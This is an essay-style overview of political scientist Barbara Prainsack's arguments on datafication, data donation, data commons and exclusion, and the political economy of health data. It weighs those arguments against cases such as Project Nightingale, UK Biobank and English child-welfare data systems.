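# Barbara Prainsack on datafication, digital commons and the political economy of data

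## Technology companies' power over data, and data donation as a response (2018–2019)

Barbara Prainsack is a political scientist at the University of Vienna who works on health, solidarity and the governance of data. She argues that a few large technology companies hold too much power over data, and that giving people more control over their own data will not correct this.

Datafication is the turning of people's bodies, actions and surroundings into digital data that somebody can store, analyse and sell. A phone logs where its owner walks, a loyalty card records what she buys, and a hospital computer tracks the course of her illness. Such records may be useful to the person they are about (the "data subject"), her doctor, researchers and advertisers. The political economy of data is the study of who gets to use these records and who earns from them, which depends on law, ownership and bargaining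 power. Prainsack's early essays deal with Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple, which she abbreviates to GAFA, a term she also uses for the dominant firms in general.

The fullest of these early statements is "Data Donation: How to Resist the iLeviathan", a chapter in Krutzinna and Floridi's *The Ethics of Medical Data Donation* (2019). Prainsack starts from the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's 1979 prediction that people would come to produce knowledge in order to sell it, and that states would lose control of it. She then argues that GAFA have become a new kind of ruler. Her partial remedy, that people donate data for public purposes, is weaker than this diagnosis.

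### The iLeviathan

In Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), people without a government live in fear of one another, so they give up much of their natural freedom to a sovereign who protects them and their property. Prainsack describes a similar bargain between users and technology companies. Users submit some of their freedoms to the companies, and in return they can talk to people far away, buy things faster and save time. For many people, Prainsack argues, saving time is a condition of holding down a job or two and running a family. The services are therefore essential to them, which makes it hard for them to refuse the companies' terms.

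She is less specific about the freedoms that people give up in exchange, and never lists them. The most likely ones are a say over who sees their data and over the rules of the places where they now shop, work and talk.

Prainsack says that GAFA no longer merely compete in markets but in effect regulate them. She takes this idea from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whose December 2017 post for the LPE Project, *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*, is mostly about Amazon. An ordinary shop competes under rules set by others, whereas Amazon runs the marketplace in which other merchants sell, influences how visible each of them is, and settles their disputes with buyers, work that a regulator or small claims court might otherwise do. Pasquale calls this functional sovereignty, meaning rule over an activity, such as retail or room rental, rather than over a territory, as a state does.

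Technology companies also have power over governments. When Amazon invited cities to bid for its second headquarters, Chicago offered to let the company keep $1.32 billion of the income tax that its own workers would pay. Prainsack argues from cases like this that the companies establish practices before regulators can catch up, and that they benefit from generous tax treatment, competition law that barely constrains multinationals, and data protection fines too small to matter to them.

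"Leviathan" is an awkward name for the power of GAFA, since Hobbes's sovereign is single and undivided and these are four companies, some of which compete with one another. Pasquale's own feudal imagery, with several "digital lords" offering order in a lawless realm, fits better. Hobbes also imagined subjects covenanting with each other to obey, while Facebook users accept the terms of service without agreeing to anything among themselves. Perhaps this difference matters less than it seems to, since Hobbes's covenant was largely a thought experiment. But terms of service are a contract that a court can strike down, whereas no court has authority over Hobbes's sovereign.

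The analogy is harder to defend because people do close their accounts, and they can shop elsewhere without legal punishment. Pasquale replies by pointing to network effects, the tendency of a service to become more valuable as more people use it. Amazon's sellers attract buyers, who in turn attract more sellers. For buyers, his example is the bother of typing card details into Target's website, which is too minor to count as subjection. For a merchant whose customers all shop on Amazon, however, leaving might mean closing the business. The analogy therefore seems to hold for people who depend on a platform for their income or their contact with others, but not for casual shoppers.

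It also understates the power of governments, which can still tax, fine and break up these companies. Prainsack's claim has to be that they mostly choose not to. That may well have been true in 2019, but governments can change their policies.

### Data as oil

Prainsack thinks technology companies benefit when they, journalists and academics compare data to oil or water, a natural resource that is of little use until somebody refines or bottles it. In her account, the comparison gives the companies a moral claim to the profits, because they built the tools that made the data usable. It also hides the people the data came from, who contributed as patients, citizens or users. Finally, it makes the companies look like public benefactors whose business is to produce evidence about the world, which she thinks helps them get away with large-scale tax avoidance and questionable uses of data.

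She counters that data are never raw, a point on which scholars of data practice largely agree. A blood-pressure reading exists because a patient came to the clinic, a nurse put on the cuff and somebody decided what to write down. Without that context, it is hard to know what the number means. This seems right, and it is enough to refute the idea that data belong to whoever extracts them.

It is less clear whether the metaphor has the political effects that Prainsack describes. She offers no evidence of how audiences respond to it, and comparing data to oil can also support arguments for regulation, taxation or public ownership. The 2017 *Economist* editorial that she cites for the comparison called for a new approach to antitrust rules, and many states tax their oil heavily or own it.

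### What it means to donate data

When a patient lets a university research project use her hospital records, most people would call it data sharing. Prainsack objects that "sharing" implies joint use, as with a car or a flat, which makes no sense once the donor is dead. People also use the word for everything from helping disease researchers to buying a DNA test online. By "donation" she means something narrower, a non-commercial transfer with nothing demanded directly in return. An obvious difficulty with the word is that someone who donates a kidney no longer has it, while the patient can still read her records. Prainsack accepts this difference and includes it in her account as multiplicity, one of three elements along with relationality and indirect reciprocity.

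Relationality means that donors and recipients already stand in social and economic relations, which shape what the gift is worth and whether anyone can accept it. Researchers should therefore honour the work the patient did in producing the records, by naming her if she agrees, and should continue to consider her interests after the transfer. She might keep access to her own file and receive news of results. If the researchers find a serious, treatable illness, they could tell her or her family. She does not keep control over how they use the data, because Prainsack thinks this would undermine the idea of donating. Prainsack even wants legislation to override a donor's refusal of all contact if clinicians think that silence would put the donor or the family in serious danger.

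Indirect reciprocity concerns what a patient who donates her records can expect from society. She gets nothing immediately in return, but she needs grounds to believe that the people who benefit will help her when she needs it. Prainsack has in mind health insurance that does not depend on the ability to pay, progressive taxation, and support for donors who come to harm. These conditions are demanding, and she describes the full version as the best case. But even a weaker version implies that a patient who could not afford a drug developed with her data has been offered a poor deal, however careful the researchers are.

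Prainsack uses the term "multiplicity" to describe how digital data can be in several places at once, serve many users independently, and leave traces after deletion. Economists usually call data "non-rival", meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Prainsack avoids that term because use by others can reduce the value of data. News of a coming merger, for example, is valuable only while few people have it.

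A patient cannot give a project exclusive rights to her records as easily as she can give away a book. When she gives away a book, she keeps no right to read, sell or burn it. In the United States, and where American law has had influence, one view treats personal data as property of this kind, a bundle of rights that the holder can transfer. European legal traditions tend to treat personal data as an inalienable possession, protected by human rights such as privacy, that therefore has no price. A European patient cannot give away exclusive rights because she never held them; she can only permit certain uses. An American patient could in theory transfer the whole bundle, but someone would then have to ensure that neither she nor anyone with her password could still open the file. Prainsack doubts that this is practicable or, if it is, desirable. She admits that the contrast between the two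 traditions is broad, but her conclusion about exclusivity does not require it to be exact.

The main objection to the whole proposal comes out of multiplicity. If a user donates the recordings from her Google speaker to a university, Google still has the recordings, the speaker and the customer. Its position in the market is what it was before. Hospital records make no better example for this purpose, since GAFA may never have held them. So a donation takes no power away from the companies in any direct sense, and the title of the essay promises more than the argument delivers. What donations might do is give public researchers material that they would otherwise lack, and so weaken the companies' claim to be the ones who produce knowledge about society. That would be worth having, but it is a long way from resisting a Leviathan. (Microsoft Research, as it happens, funded the project behind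 Krutzinna and Floridi's volume.)

Prainsack argues that data donation can change the political economy of data for the better only if the institutions that run it are trustworthy and protect donors and data users both as individuals and as members of a society. Under those conditions, she sees donation as a bridge between the two usual responses to data power, more control for each person and more control for the collective. The institution she describes in most detail is a new kind of public body.

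### Harm Mitigation Bodies

Prainsack developed this idea with Aisling McMahon, a legal scholar, and Alena Buyx, a medical ethicist. *Big Data Governance Needs More Collective Responsibility* (McMahon, Buyx and Prainsack 2019) opens with two vignettes. Paula has a miscarriage, and for months afterwards she receives advertisements congratulating her on her baby's "milestones". She suspects that one of her doctors passed her details to retailers, but she cannot prove it. Mustafa pays more than twice what his friend paid for the same flight, and concludes that the airline's software had detected that he was browsing expensive coffee machines. Even if he is right, the airline has not broken the law.

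Ordinary legal redress helps neither Paula nor Mustafa. It typically requires proof that a particular act by a particular party caused the harm, and often that the act was unlawful. Paula cannot trace her data through many copies and companies, and Mustafa has no unlawful act to complain of. Other people are harmed by data that were never theirs, such as a woman who is given a lower score because of her postcode. McMahon and colleagues add that penalties are often too low to deter bad practice, and that group complaints under the EU's data protection regulation still require an infringement.

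A Harm Mitigation Body would be a national institution, subsidiary to the courts, to which anyone in this position could apply. Applicants would have to show that the harm was significant, undue and plausibly connected to data use. The standard for plausibility is deliberately low, requiring only that a reasonable person think the harm could have resulted from the data use. Applicants would not have to show that it did, or that anyone had broken a rule.

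The body could then take any or all of three actions. It could report the harm to those who control the data and suggest how to avoid it in future. It could tell the applicant what will change, and apologise if appropriate. As a last resort, it could provide financial support. Companies that control data would fund the body with a percentage of their profits, and non-profit organisations with a percentage of their funding. An earlier version of the idea appears as "harm mitigation funds" in Prainsack and Buyx's *Thinking ethical and regulatory frameworks in medicine from the perspective of solidarity* (2016).

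The payments count as support, not compensation, though the difference may be small in practice. In the essay, Prainsack says they are not meant to be proportionate to the financial loss. McMahon and colleagues would have them reflect the degree of harm, and mention 60 per cent of the loss as one possible figure if money is short.

Their best real case supports only part of the design. In Massachusetts, face-recognition software matched a driver named Gass with another licence holder, and the authorities suspended Gass's licence. He got it back at a hearing eleven days later but lost his claim for damages. The case supports offering help without proof of fault. Because the cause of the harm was clear, it gives little support for offering help without proof of cause, where the risk of paying the wrong people is greater.

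McMahon and colleagues also suggest that harm may not be undue if a person signed up to a web service knowing that its data practices were poor. This is in tension with the diagnosis that the body is meant to address. If people submit to these services because they cannot run their lives without them, according to the iLeviathan argument, then knowing the terms is no reason to refuse them help.

### Giving data away or lending them

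Patrik Hummel, Matthias Braun and Peter Dabrock, ethicists at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, defend data donation in the same volume from the opposite starting point, the sovereignty of the individual. They argue that sovereignty over one's data includes the power to do things with others as well as the power to exclude them, and that giving can create social bonds and recognition in a way that selling does not.

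It is hard to treat data donation as a gift when a patient donates her records, because neither she nor the researchers can foresee what later analysis will reveal. A patient who consents to almost any use barely knows what she is giving. But if she keeps a say over each new use, she has not let go of the data, and it is odd to call that a gift. Hummel, Braun and Dabrock conclude that data donations are best understood as loans, which the donor can recall.

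Prainsack would have the patient give up control and rely on good institutions. Treating the data as a loan seems safer where institutions are bad, but the multiplicity of data makes them hard to return. The project has to delete every copy, and the patient must take its word that it has done so. Both accounts therefore depend on recipients who deserve trust.

Work with actual donors supports this. In *Sensitive data donation in practice*, Gómez Ortega (2025) reflects on three small projects in which donors could withdraw at any time, and admits there was no technical way to guarantee that nobody would copy the data. Thirty-five people donated logs from a menstrual-tracking app, 22 donated Google Assistant recordings, and 20 athletes donated data from Garmin or Apple devices. Of the 22 Google donors, 21 removed nothing before donating. Donors then found the voices of friends, relatives and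 neighbours in the recordings and felt that they had violated those people's privacy, though none withdrew. With so few volunteers, the proportions mean little. The other people's voices matter more, because nobody had asked those people for permission, and neither the donor's consent nor the right to withdraw solves that problem.

The same projects show how much donors depend on the companies. Each donor had to request a copy of their data from the company and then upload it. Garmin's download link expired after three days, and some people missed the deadline. In June 2023 the layout of Garmin's files changed mid-project, so some donations arrived without the heart-rate data. Even if the companies intended no harm, relying on their export tools is a weakness if donation is meant to resist dominant companies.

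Schnurr, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Data Donations*, describe data donation as still in its infancy. They cite a survey in which only ten per cent of Swiss internet users knew of it, and studies in which willing donors gave up when the process was long or complicated. Those who do donate may be mostly people who are good with technology and relaxed about privacy, which is a problem for research that has to represent a whole population. Schnurr and colleagues also accept that donors may be paid, which Prainsack's definition rules out, though they warn that payment could crowd out the wish to help.

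Public authorities have done more than one would expect from the iLeviathan argument. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 created a register of recognised "data altruism" organisations, and donors can get their files from Google or Garmin because of European rights of access and portability. Schnurr and colleagues contrast individual donation, which is hard to scale up, with Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, under which researchers would get data directly from the platforms. Such a rule looks like the more promising way to loosen the companies' hold on data, because it does not depend on who volunteers.

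## Who is excluded from a data commons (2019)

If donating data leaves the companies about as powerful as before, people might do better to own data together. By 2019, a growing number of scholars were proposing this under the name "data commons". In *Logged out* (2019), an article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, Prainsack supports data commons in principle but argues that their advocates have paid little attention to who is excluded from them. A commons that excludes the wrong people, or nobody, may do nothing about the power of large companies.

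### Individual control, collective control and payment for data

Prainsack divides responses to the power of companies like Google into two camps. The Individual Control camp wants each person to decide what happens to her data. Its members think people own their data, at least morally, and some want companies to pay for the data they use. The Collective Control camp doubts that stronger individual rights can offset the companies' power, and wants people to own and govern data jointly. Prainsack counts her own work as part of Collective Control.

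She argues against paying people for their data in *Jumping to exclusions* (2019), a blog post that accompanies the article. People short of cash would be the most tempted to sell their privacy, so payment would deepen the division between those who give data and those who take them. She also thinks payment suits anyone who would rather deal with people individually than face a collective response.

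There are economic reasons to expect little from payment anyway. *From industrial to digital citizenship* notes that personal data often have no value until somebody combines and processes them, which takes expensive infrastructure. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz (2021), in *Embedding European values in data governance*, add that one person's data reveal things about other people. If most of a woman's friends sell their data, a company can infer a good deal about her without buying hers, so the price falls.

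Prainsack's worry about the poor is harder to assess. Poor people already hand over their data in return for free services, and a ban on payment would not stop them but only deny them the money. The worry holds only if payment would lead people to share data they now keep to themselves. This is plausible, since an insurer might offer cash for a constant record of where someone goes, but the post gives no evidence of how large the effect would be.

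Her point about dealing with people one at a time does not apply to collective bargaining. Zygmuntowski and colleagues discuss the technologist Jaron Lanier's idea of data labour unions, which would negotiate for many people at once. They object that such a union still treats data as something to sell. That objection will concern only people who already think data should not be sold.

### Why a commons needs the power to exclude

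A lake can belong to a state, to one person or company, to a group such as a village, or to nobody. These are the four property regimes in Prainsack's argument: state property, individual property, common property and open access. Under open access nobody holds property rights to the lake, so nobody can keep anyone else out. (The term has nothing to do with free access to research papers.)

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people inevitably ruin a shared pasture. A herder who adds a cow keeps the whole gain, while all the herders share the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding cows. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had mistaken open access for every kind of shared ownership. Garrido-Merchán (2026) recounts in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that Ostrom documented irrigation systems, fisheries and alpine pastures that clearly defined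 groups ran under their own rules, many of them for centuries. Such a group has to be able to exclude outsiders, because otherwise strangers can take the fish that its members leave in the lake.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig uses "commons" differently, for a resource that is open to all, as do many writers on digital commons. *Dismantling AI capitalism*, for instance, defines the commons as resources "accessible to all members of society". This usage makes sense for an encyclopaedia or a piece of free software, since nobody loses anything when a stranger copies it.

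Prainsack sides with Ostrom, but more because of inequality than overuse. She argues that when everyone can use a resource, the people who are already powerful will probably make the best use of it, often at the expense of everyone else. If a city puts its traffic records online, for example, a residents' association and Google can both download them, but Google can combine them with data on the movements of millions of phones and has the engineers to turn the result into a product.

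The residents may still gain something from the records. They are worse off than before only if Google's product hurts them, for example by sending more cars down their street. So the argument shows that open access tends to widen the gap between the strong and the weak, but not that it harms the weak. The claim about the gap is probably enough for Prainsack, whose subject is the distribution of power.

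### Which of Ostrom's principles work for data

Ostrom found that long-lived commons tend to share eight features, called her design principles. Prainsack examines which of them apply to digital data. The multiplicity of data makes this difficult.

| Ostrom's principle | In a village fishery | For digital data, according to Prainsack |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows where the fishing ground ends and who may fish there | Fails |
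| Fit to local conditions | Catch limits suit the local stock, and members contribute to upkeep | Becomes difficult |
| Collective choice | Most people who live under the rules can help to change them | Survives |
| Monitoring | Those who check the catch are members or answer to them | Survives |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence costs little, repeated offences cost more | Survives |
| Conflict resolution | Members can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and nearby | Survives |
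| Recognised self-governance | The state does not challenge the members' right to make rules | Fails |
| Nested layers | Village bodies sit within regional ones | Fails |

Data have no physical boundary like the shoreline of a fishing ground. Copies of the same hospital records may sit on a server in Vienna, on a researcher's laptop in Toronto and in a company's cloud account. Each copy may also fall under a different legal system, so the members of a data commons would need several governments to respect their rules. Nested layers of governance depend on the local resource being part of a regional one, as a stream is part of a river basin, but data have no such geography. This also makes it hard to say what "local conditions" would be.

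Prainsack's objection seems too pessimistic about boundaries. Garrido-Merchán, who applies all eight principles to artificial intelligence, draws the boundary around the institution. The institution has to settle which data belong to the pool and who belongs to the community that governs it. A data commons can do both even if copies exist elsewhere. State recognition is also possible within one jurisdiction, as the EU's register of data altruism organisations shows. The objection is strongest where data have already crossed a border or left the pool.

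### Four types of exclusion

The power to exclude people can itself do harm, so Prainsack distinguishes four things a commons might exclude them from: contributing data, using the data, benefiting from them, and governing the commons. Someone may be excluded from some of these but not others. For example, a patient may contribute her records to a research database and benefit from the findings, but have no access to the data and no vote on what happens to them.

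Prainsack asks whether any given exclusion is unjust and whether it harms people's fundamental needs. A city health department might, for example, build a database from an app in which residents report their symptoms, and use it to decide where to open clinics. People without internet access would be missing from the database, most of them not by choice. They are likely to be older or poorer than average, so the exclusion would add to a disadvantage they already have, and it is hard to see how it could be just. It would also harm a fundamental need, because the department would see few cases of illness in their neighbourhoods and might put the clinics elsewhere. The department ought therefore to collect the missing data in some other way, perhaps through family doctors or on paper.

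The same residents may also be excluded from governance if the department consults the public through the app. Adding their symptoms to the database would not give them a say in governance.

The department might instead refuse to admit a drug company unless it shares its profits. The company would lose a business opportunity, which is not a fundamental need, and asking it to pay for something that others built is not obviously unjust. The refusal is therefore acceptable on both counts. But if the company would have used the data to develop a medicine that patients elsewhere badly need, the refusal harms those patients' fundamental needs, even though it may still be fair to the company. The two questions then have different answers, and somebody has to decide which matters more.

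Prainsack ends by expanding Ostrom's eight principles into ten. Ostrom's list mostly protects people who already belong to a commons, and Prainsack mainly adds concern for those the commons excludes. The same concern makes her wary of data cooperatives, whose members pool their data for mutual benefit. In *Solidarity-based data governance*, Prainsack (2021) warns that they can foster an exclusive or even elitist solidarity among their members. For example, a cooperative of healthy, well-paid people might bargain well for its members without helping anyone else.

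### What exclusion protects

People who share a fishery exclude outsiders so that the fish don't run out. Copying a database doesn't use it up, so an obvious objection is that excluding anyone from it is wasteful.

*We must discuss research environments* makes this case for scientific data, arguing that restricting data leads to low growth and little innovation if open use would not congest them. In the 1980s, Britain's Ordnance Survey decided to charge premium prices for its spatial databases, while the United States made many location databases free. The American community of geographical data scientists then grew by "several orders of magnitude" more than the British one. That figure is hard to believe, given that the United States has only about five times as many people, and a comparison of two countries cannot isolate the effect of price. It is still plausible that free data helped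 the American community grow more. *Rethinking GLAMs as commons* goes further and argues that digital commons, like free software, benefit their users more as more people use them.

Defenders of exclusion have several answers. Garrido-Merchán, drawing on later work by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, points out that somebody has to clean, document and host a dataset, and that the labour and servers are limited. This is true, but it is a better argument for charging heavy users than for excluding them. Zygmuntowski and colleagues stretch overuse to include a dominant company using the data to capture a market, or misuse that destroys people's trust in digital systems. In these cases the data remain intact, and the damage is to people and institutions. That is close to Prainsack's view, since she worries more about who gains from a commons than about whether the data will last.

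Excluding people from data can protect a resource that people can use up. Perhaps the best example is Science of the Seas, a project in India described in *Towards a Sustainable Data Commons Ecosystem* (Méndez de Andés and Sonmez 2026), a report based on interviews with people who run open data projects in twelve countries. Fishing communities in the project decide which details of their fishing grounds to withhold or blur, because a map of the grounds is easy to copy and a fleet with better boats could use it to take the fish.

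These arguments justify exclusion only where a particular use would do identifiable damage, which is less often than the analogy with pasture suggests. For much non-personal data, such as readings from industrial machines, the presumption might well be against exclusion. *An Alternative to Data Ownership* (2022) proposes a commons for such data, to release them from the control of whoever holds them and make them available to many users.

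### Who decides

In the companion post, Prainsack says that those who govern a commons must be able to set its rules and exclude people. But a commons can also exclude people from governing it, and they would then have no say over whether their exclusion was unjust. A majority of members may have every reason to find it fair, and Prainsack does not name an outside judge in the post.

Zygmuntowski and colleagues propose giving this job to public authorities. They sort proposals for governing data by who controls the data and who gets the value. Individuals might control their own data and sell them for private gain, or pool them in cooperatives for a wider benefit. Companies might exchange data among themselves for profit. In a public data commons, the model they favour, public bodies act as custodians of data from citizens and companies, and direct the value to public welfare. European law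 and rights would guide decisions about whom to admit, and citizens and other interested parties would take part in governing. They cite Prainsack for the view that deciding who is excluded, and why, is central to the design.

An outsider to such a commons can at least vote and go to court. But the arrangement looks much like state property, and a government can abuse data too. Zygmuntowski and colleagues acknowledge that a public organisation may rig the system, and rely on shared governance to prevent it. Open Future's *Data Commons Primer* (2022) builds on similar elements (managed access, collective governance and public value) but emphasises democratic oversight by a trusted community more.

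It is often unclear who this community would be. In *Data commons*, van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia (2024) define a data commons as a community that governs data and its relationships, and distinguish "thin" communities from "thick" ones. Carmakers that share a server for vehicle data are a thin community, because they share a problem to solve and little else. An Indigenous people that claims authority over data about itself is a thick one, with a common language, history and way of life. Van Maanen and colleagues suspect that some problems call for public regulation, and that commons may become a stopgap where regulators have not done their work.

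This distinction helps with Prainsack's problem. The fishing communities in India can reasonably decide for themselves who sees their fishing grounds. The people in a national health database have little in common beyond having been ill, and most will never attend a meeting about it. It therefore seems better for a public body bound by law to decide who is excluded than for the members who attend to vote on it.

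### Enforcing exclusion after data have been copied

Even a fair rule about who may use data does little if users can take copies of the data. Zygmuntowski and colleagues propose keeping the data where they are and having researchers send in their algorithms and receive only the results. Auditors would monitor access, and violators would face rising fines and then a ban. This would give the commons the clear boundary that Prainsack thinks digital data cannot have.

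UK Biobank, a charity that gives approved researchers access to volunteers' health data, already had part of this system, and it failed. Hallam (2026) reported in *UK: Health data listed for sale on Alibaba in China* that three vendors were offering UK Biobank data on one of Alibaba's sites in April 2026, and that one listing covered 500,000 people. UK Biobank requires researchers to work on a restricted cloud platform. It believes, according to its *Oversight Committee Report June 2026* (2026), that the people responsible modified de-identified records of individual participants and exported them from the platform. In one case, someone got in through a registered researcher's account.

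Alibaba removed the listings, with support from the British and Chinese governments. UK Biobank banned the investigators and institutions involved, and suspended all access to its platform while it introduced a strict limit on the size of files researchers could take away. Its *A message to our participants* adds that, as far as UK Biobank had been advised, nobody had bought the data.

UK Biobank is not a commons in Prainsack's sense, because its volunteers do not own or run it. A commons would still face the same problem. The ban stops the institutions from taking more data but does not affect any copies they kept. The listings were discovered on a public marketplace, and someone who used the data quietly might never have been found. Monitoring and sanctions remain in Prainsack's version of Ostrom's list, but they work much less well without a boundary. Her Harm Mitigation Bodies are a partial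 answer, since they could support people harmed by the leak without tracing the copy, though they could not get the data back.

The new limit on file sizes also has a drawback, because it applies to every researcher on the platform, including those who had done nothing wrong.

### Data commons that train AI models

AI companies' large-scale use of open resources has since borne out much of Prainsack's warning about open access. Avila (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, points out that today's generative models would not exist without encyclopaedia pages, discussion forums, computer code and digitised books that are free for anyone to use, and asks who benefits. Yet very few organisations can afford to train a leading model on this material.

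Some people who supply data now want to stop companies from using it. Méndez de Andés and Sonmez report that some graphic designers have taken their work off Instagram so that Meta cannot mine it, while others need to stay visible to clients. Designers who depend on that visibility have the right to leave but can make little use of it.

Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation that Lessig co-founded, has changed its position for similar reasons. It writes standard licences that authors use to let others reuse their work, and had planned a set of "signals" to let them tell AI developers their preferences. In its *Update on CC Signals* (2026), Creative Commons concedes that signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power. The licences may not help either, because some countries' laws permit AI training whatever the licence says. Creative Commons now accepts that conditional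 access is sometimes better than none, which brings it closer to Ostrom's idea of a commons than to Lessig's.

Creative Commons also worries about exclusion that goes too far. Its *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) describes how news publishers block automated visitors, which hampers archivists, and X put its data behind a paywall, which hampers researchers. The barriers are meant for AI companies, but they apply to all machine use. Creative Commons is therefore developing a legal tool that would let libraries, archives and other custodians set terms for the use of a whole collection. Bulk users might face more conditions, while public-interest uses would face none. In Prainsack's terms, the tool is meant to exclude a company from unrestricted use without excluding a historian. Its success will depend on whether custodians can tell the two apart and take the company to court.

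Other proposals start from new collections. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) sets out six principles for governing training data as a commons that commercial interests cannot easily capture. *The Data Commons Landscape* (GovLab, 2025) counts 60 data commons that support AI development, about a third of them devoted to culture, language and preserving knowledge. The GovLab searched only in English, so there are probably more.

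A well-governed collection may still change little, because training a model also takes computing power. Garrido-Merchán argues that a commons in one layer of AI is fragile if companies control the others, and that computing power is the easiest layer to exclude people from. A language community could withhold its recordings from companies and give them to a university instead, but it would then have to find computing power for the university to train a model on them.

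## The 2020 special issue on the political economy of digital data

Donated data and data commons operate in an economy that large companies and governments already shape. In 2020 Prainsack edited a special issue of the journal *Policy Studies* (volume 41, issue 5) about that economy, and wrote its introduction, its conclusion and one of its six papers. In the conclusion, *Oil crisis* (2020), she explains that the contributors think governance should deal with existing political and economic structures, because these concentrate power and resources. They do not ask how to make data use "more ethical" within those structures.

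If a hospital sends patient records to a technology company, for instance, a clearer consent form might make the deal more ethical. A structural remedy might be to fund hospital software publicly, so that the hospital no longer needs the company.

Only one of the six papers, on child welfare, is based mainly on new interviews and documents. The others are based mostly on concepts, published research and examples.

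### Two hospital data deals

Prainsack's introduction opens with Project Nightingale, which made the news in November 2019. Ascension, a large American hospital chain, had transferred patients' records to Google without the patients' consent. Prainsack calls this a massive leak and an outrageous breach, particularly because Ascension had not "even bothered to encrypt the files".

The scale described is correct. Alder, the editor of *The HIPAA Journal*, reported that Google had already received the data of around 10 million of about 50 million patients. Google (2019) conceded in a letter to US senators that patients typically cannot opt out when a healthcare provider passes their records to a service company.

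"Leak" is the wrong word, however. O'Reilly, in *Google-Ascension deal comes as concerns rise on use of health data*, describes this kind of contract as a long-standing and legal way to share identifiable records under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The claim about encryption is also doubtful. Google Cloud said that it kept the data encrypted with dedicated keys, though that describes only storage, not transfer. A whistleblower had complained that the records were not de-identified, which is a separate issue because an encrypted file can still contain names.

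*The HIPAA Journal* reported that the senators found Google's answers incomplete and turned to Ascension. Google later developed the search tool it had tried out with Ascension into a product called Care Studio.

The introduction's second case is the Royal Free, a London hospital trust that gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, access to the records of 1.6 million patients for an app called Streams. In 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner found that the trust had broken data protection law. Prainsack writes that the project never succeeded in developing software to detect kidney disease. This is too strong, because Royal Free staff used Streams to detect acute kidney injury, although the app relied on a standard NHS formula and not on AI. Google later retired the app. English courts threw out a claim on behalf of all the patients because the claimant could not show that every one of them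 had a viable case.

Prainsack's argument still holds after these corrections, and Project Nightingale supports it better as a lawful deal than as a leak. If Ascension had broken the law, the remedy would be to enforce it, but it apparently had not, so objectors would have to change either the law or the hospitals' dependence on companies like Google.

### Harms that the GDPR misses

European patients have more protection, mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. In *Fit for purpose?*, Marelli, Lievevrouw and Van Hoyweghen (2020) draw on earlier scholarship to argue that the GDPR fits digital health badly. It requires organisations to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose, but people who build machine-learning systems want as much good data as possible and want to reuse it for purposes they have not thought of yet.

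Marelli and colleagues also argue that the GDPR does too little to address harms from prediction. A model built only from the records of consenting patients may still rate someone outside that group as likely to fall ill, making it harder for her to get insurance.

Article 22 of the regulation partly addresses this by giving people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone, with explicit consent as one exception. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* (2024) points out that consent means less here than in medicine, where a doctor has to explain the risks and alternatives to the particular patient. An organisation can also try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the machine's recommendation. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole by ruling that a credit score can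 itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

Consent has become more important as health data move out of clinics. *Emerging shadow health systems* (2026) discusses ChatGPT Health, which links a user's health data from different sources. A doctor who holds the same data has a duty of confidentiality, but the chatbot is subject mainly to contract terms and the GDPR's consent requirements.

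Marelli and colleagues also share the Collective Control camp's doubt about individual rights. As Prainsack reports their view, notice and consent cannot correct unequal power. A defender of the GDPR could reply that correcting it is a job for competition law. That seems a fair defence of the regulation, but Prainsack is criticising the whole system, which includes competition law.

### Child welfare systems in three English councils

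The best evidence for a structural approach comes from *Datafied child welfare services* (Redden, Dencik and Warne, 2020), a study of systems that three councils used to combine data about families.

| Council | Who built the system | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol | The council | Combining 35 datasets on 54,000 families, and scoring young people's risk of sexual exploitation |
| Hackney | Xantura, a private company working with Ernst & Young | Sending social workers monthly risk profiles of the families most in need of intervention |
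| Manchester | IBM, with changes by the council | Letting caseworkers look up families across 16 datasets, without predicting risk |

Redden and colleagues interviewed five managers and developers of the systems and ten members of civil society organisations. They also sent 423 freedom of information requests and used software to collect documents from government and media websites. They did not interview the families.

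They trace all three systems to financial pressures and incentives. Spending on children's services in England had fallen by 20 per cent in real terms over ten years, so councils were looking for savings. The government's Troubled Families Programme also offered councils £448 million in its first phase and £920 million in its second. To claim money in the second phase, a council had to find families who met two of six criteria, such as truancy, unemployment or domestic violence, which was hardly possible without linking records from several agencies.

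Better privacy rules would not have removed this incentive. Hackney told families about its system only through a notice on its website and gave them no way to opt out. It argued that telling them more might prejudice interventions and harm the company's commercial interests. Manchester sought consent, but its caseworkers still looked for troubled families because the government paid for them.

Here central government, rather than GAFA, held most of the power. Bristol built its own system to keep control of it. A political economy of data limited to technology companies would leave this out.

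Prainsack correctly reports in *Oil crisis* that Redden and colleagues found no evidence that automation makes child welfare systems more effective. They also found that nobody had properly measured the effects of the predictive systems, and Hackney's developers said councils lacked the baseline figures needed to do so. The study therefore gives no evidence that prediction made services less effective either. Prainsack also mentions case workers' loss of engagement, but Redden and colleagues mostly record fears that social workers will lose skills and status.

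There are still good reasons to be wary of the predictions. Redden and colleagues cite a model in Los Angeles that wrongly flagged people 96 per cent of the time. A false alarm may lead a social worker to visit a family that has done nothing wrong, and the family may remain labelled afterwards. They therefore ask whether councils should use predictive systems at all, a question Prainsack takes up. Hackney cancelled its pilot in late 2019.

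### Is it slavery?

Mick Chisnall's *Digital slavery, time for abolition?* (2020) makes the most radical proposal in the issue. He thinks "privacy" is too mild a word for what is at stake when companies and governments trade in personal data, and that "slavery" is more accurate. A slave is someone else's property, and Chisnall regards people's data as part of the self, so whoever owns the data owns part of the person. A slave also cannot govern her own life, and he argues that organisations use data to steer people in ways they cannot see.

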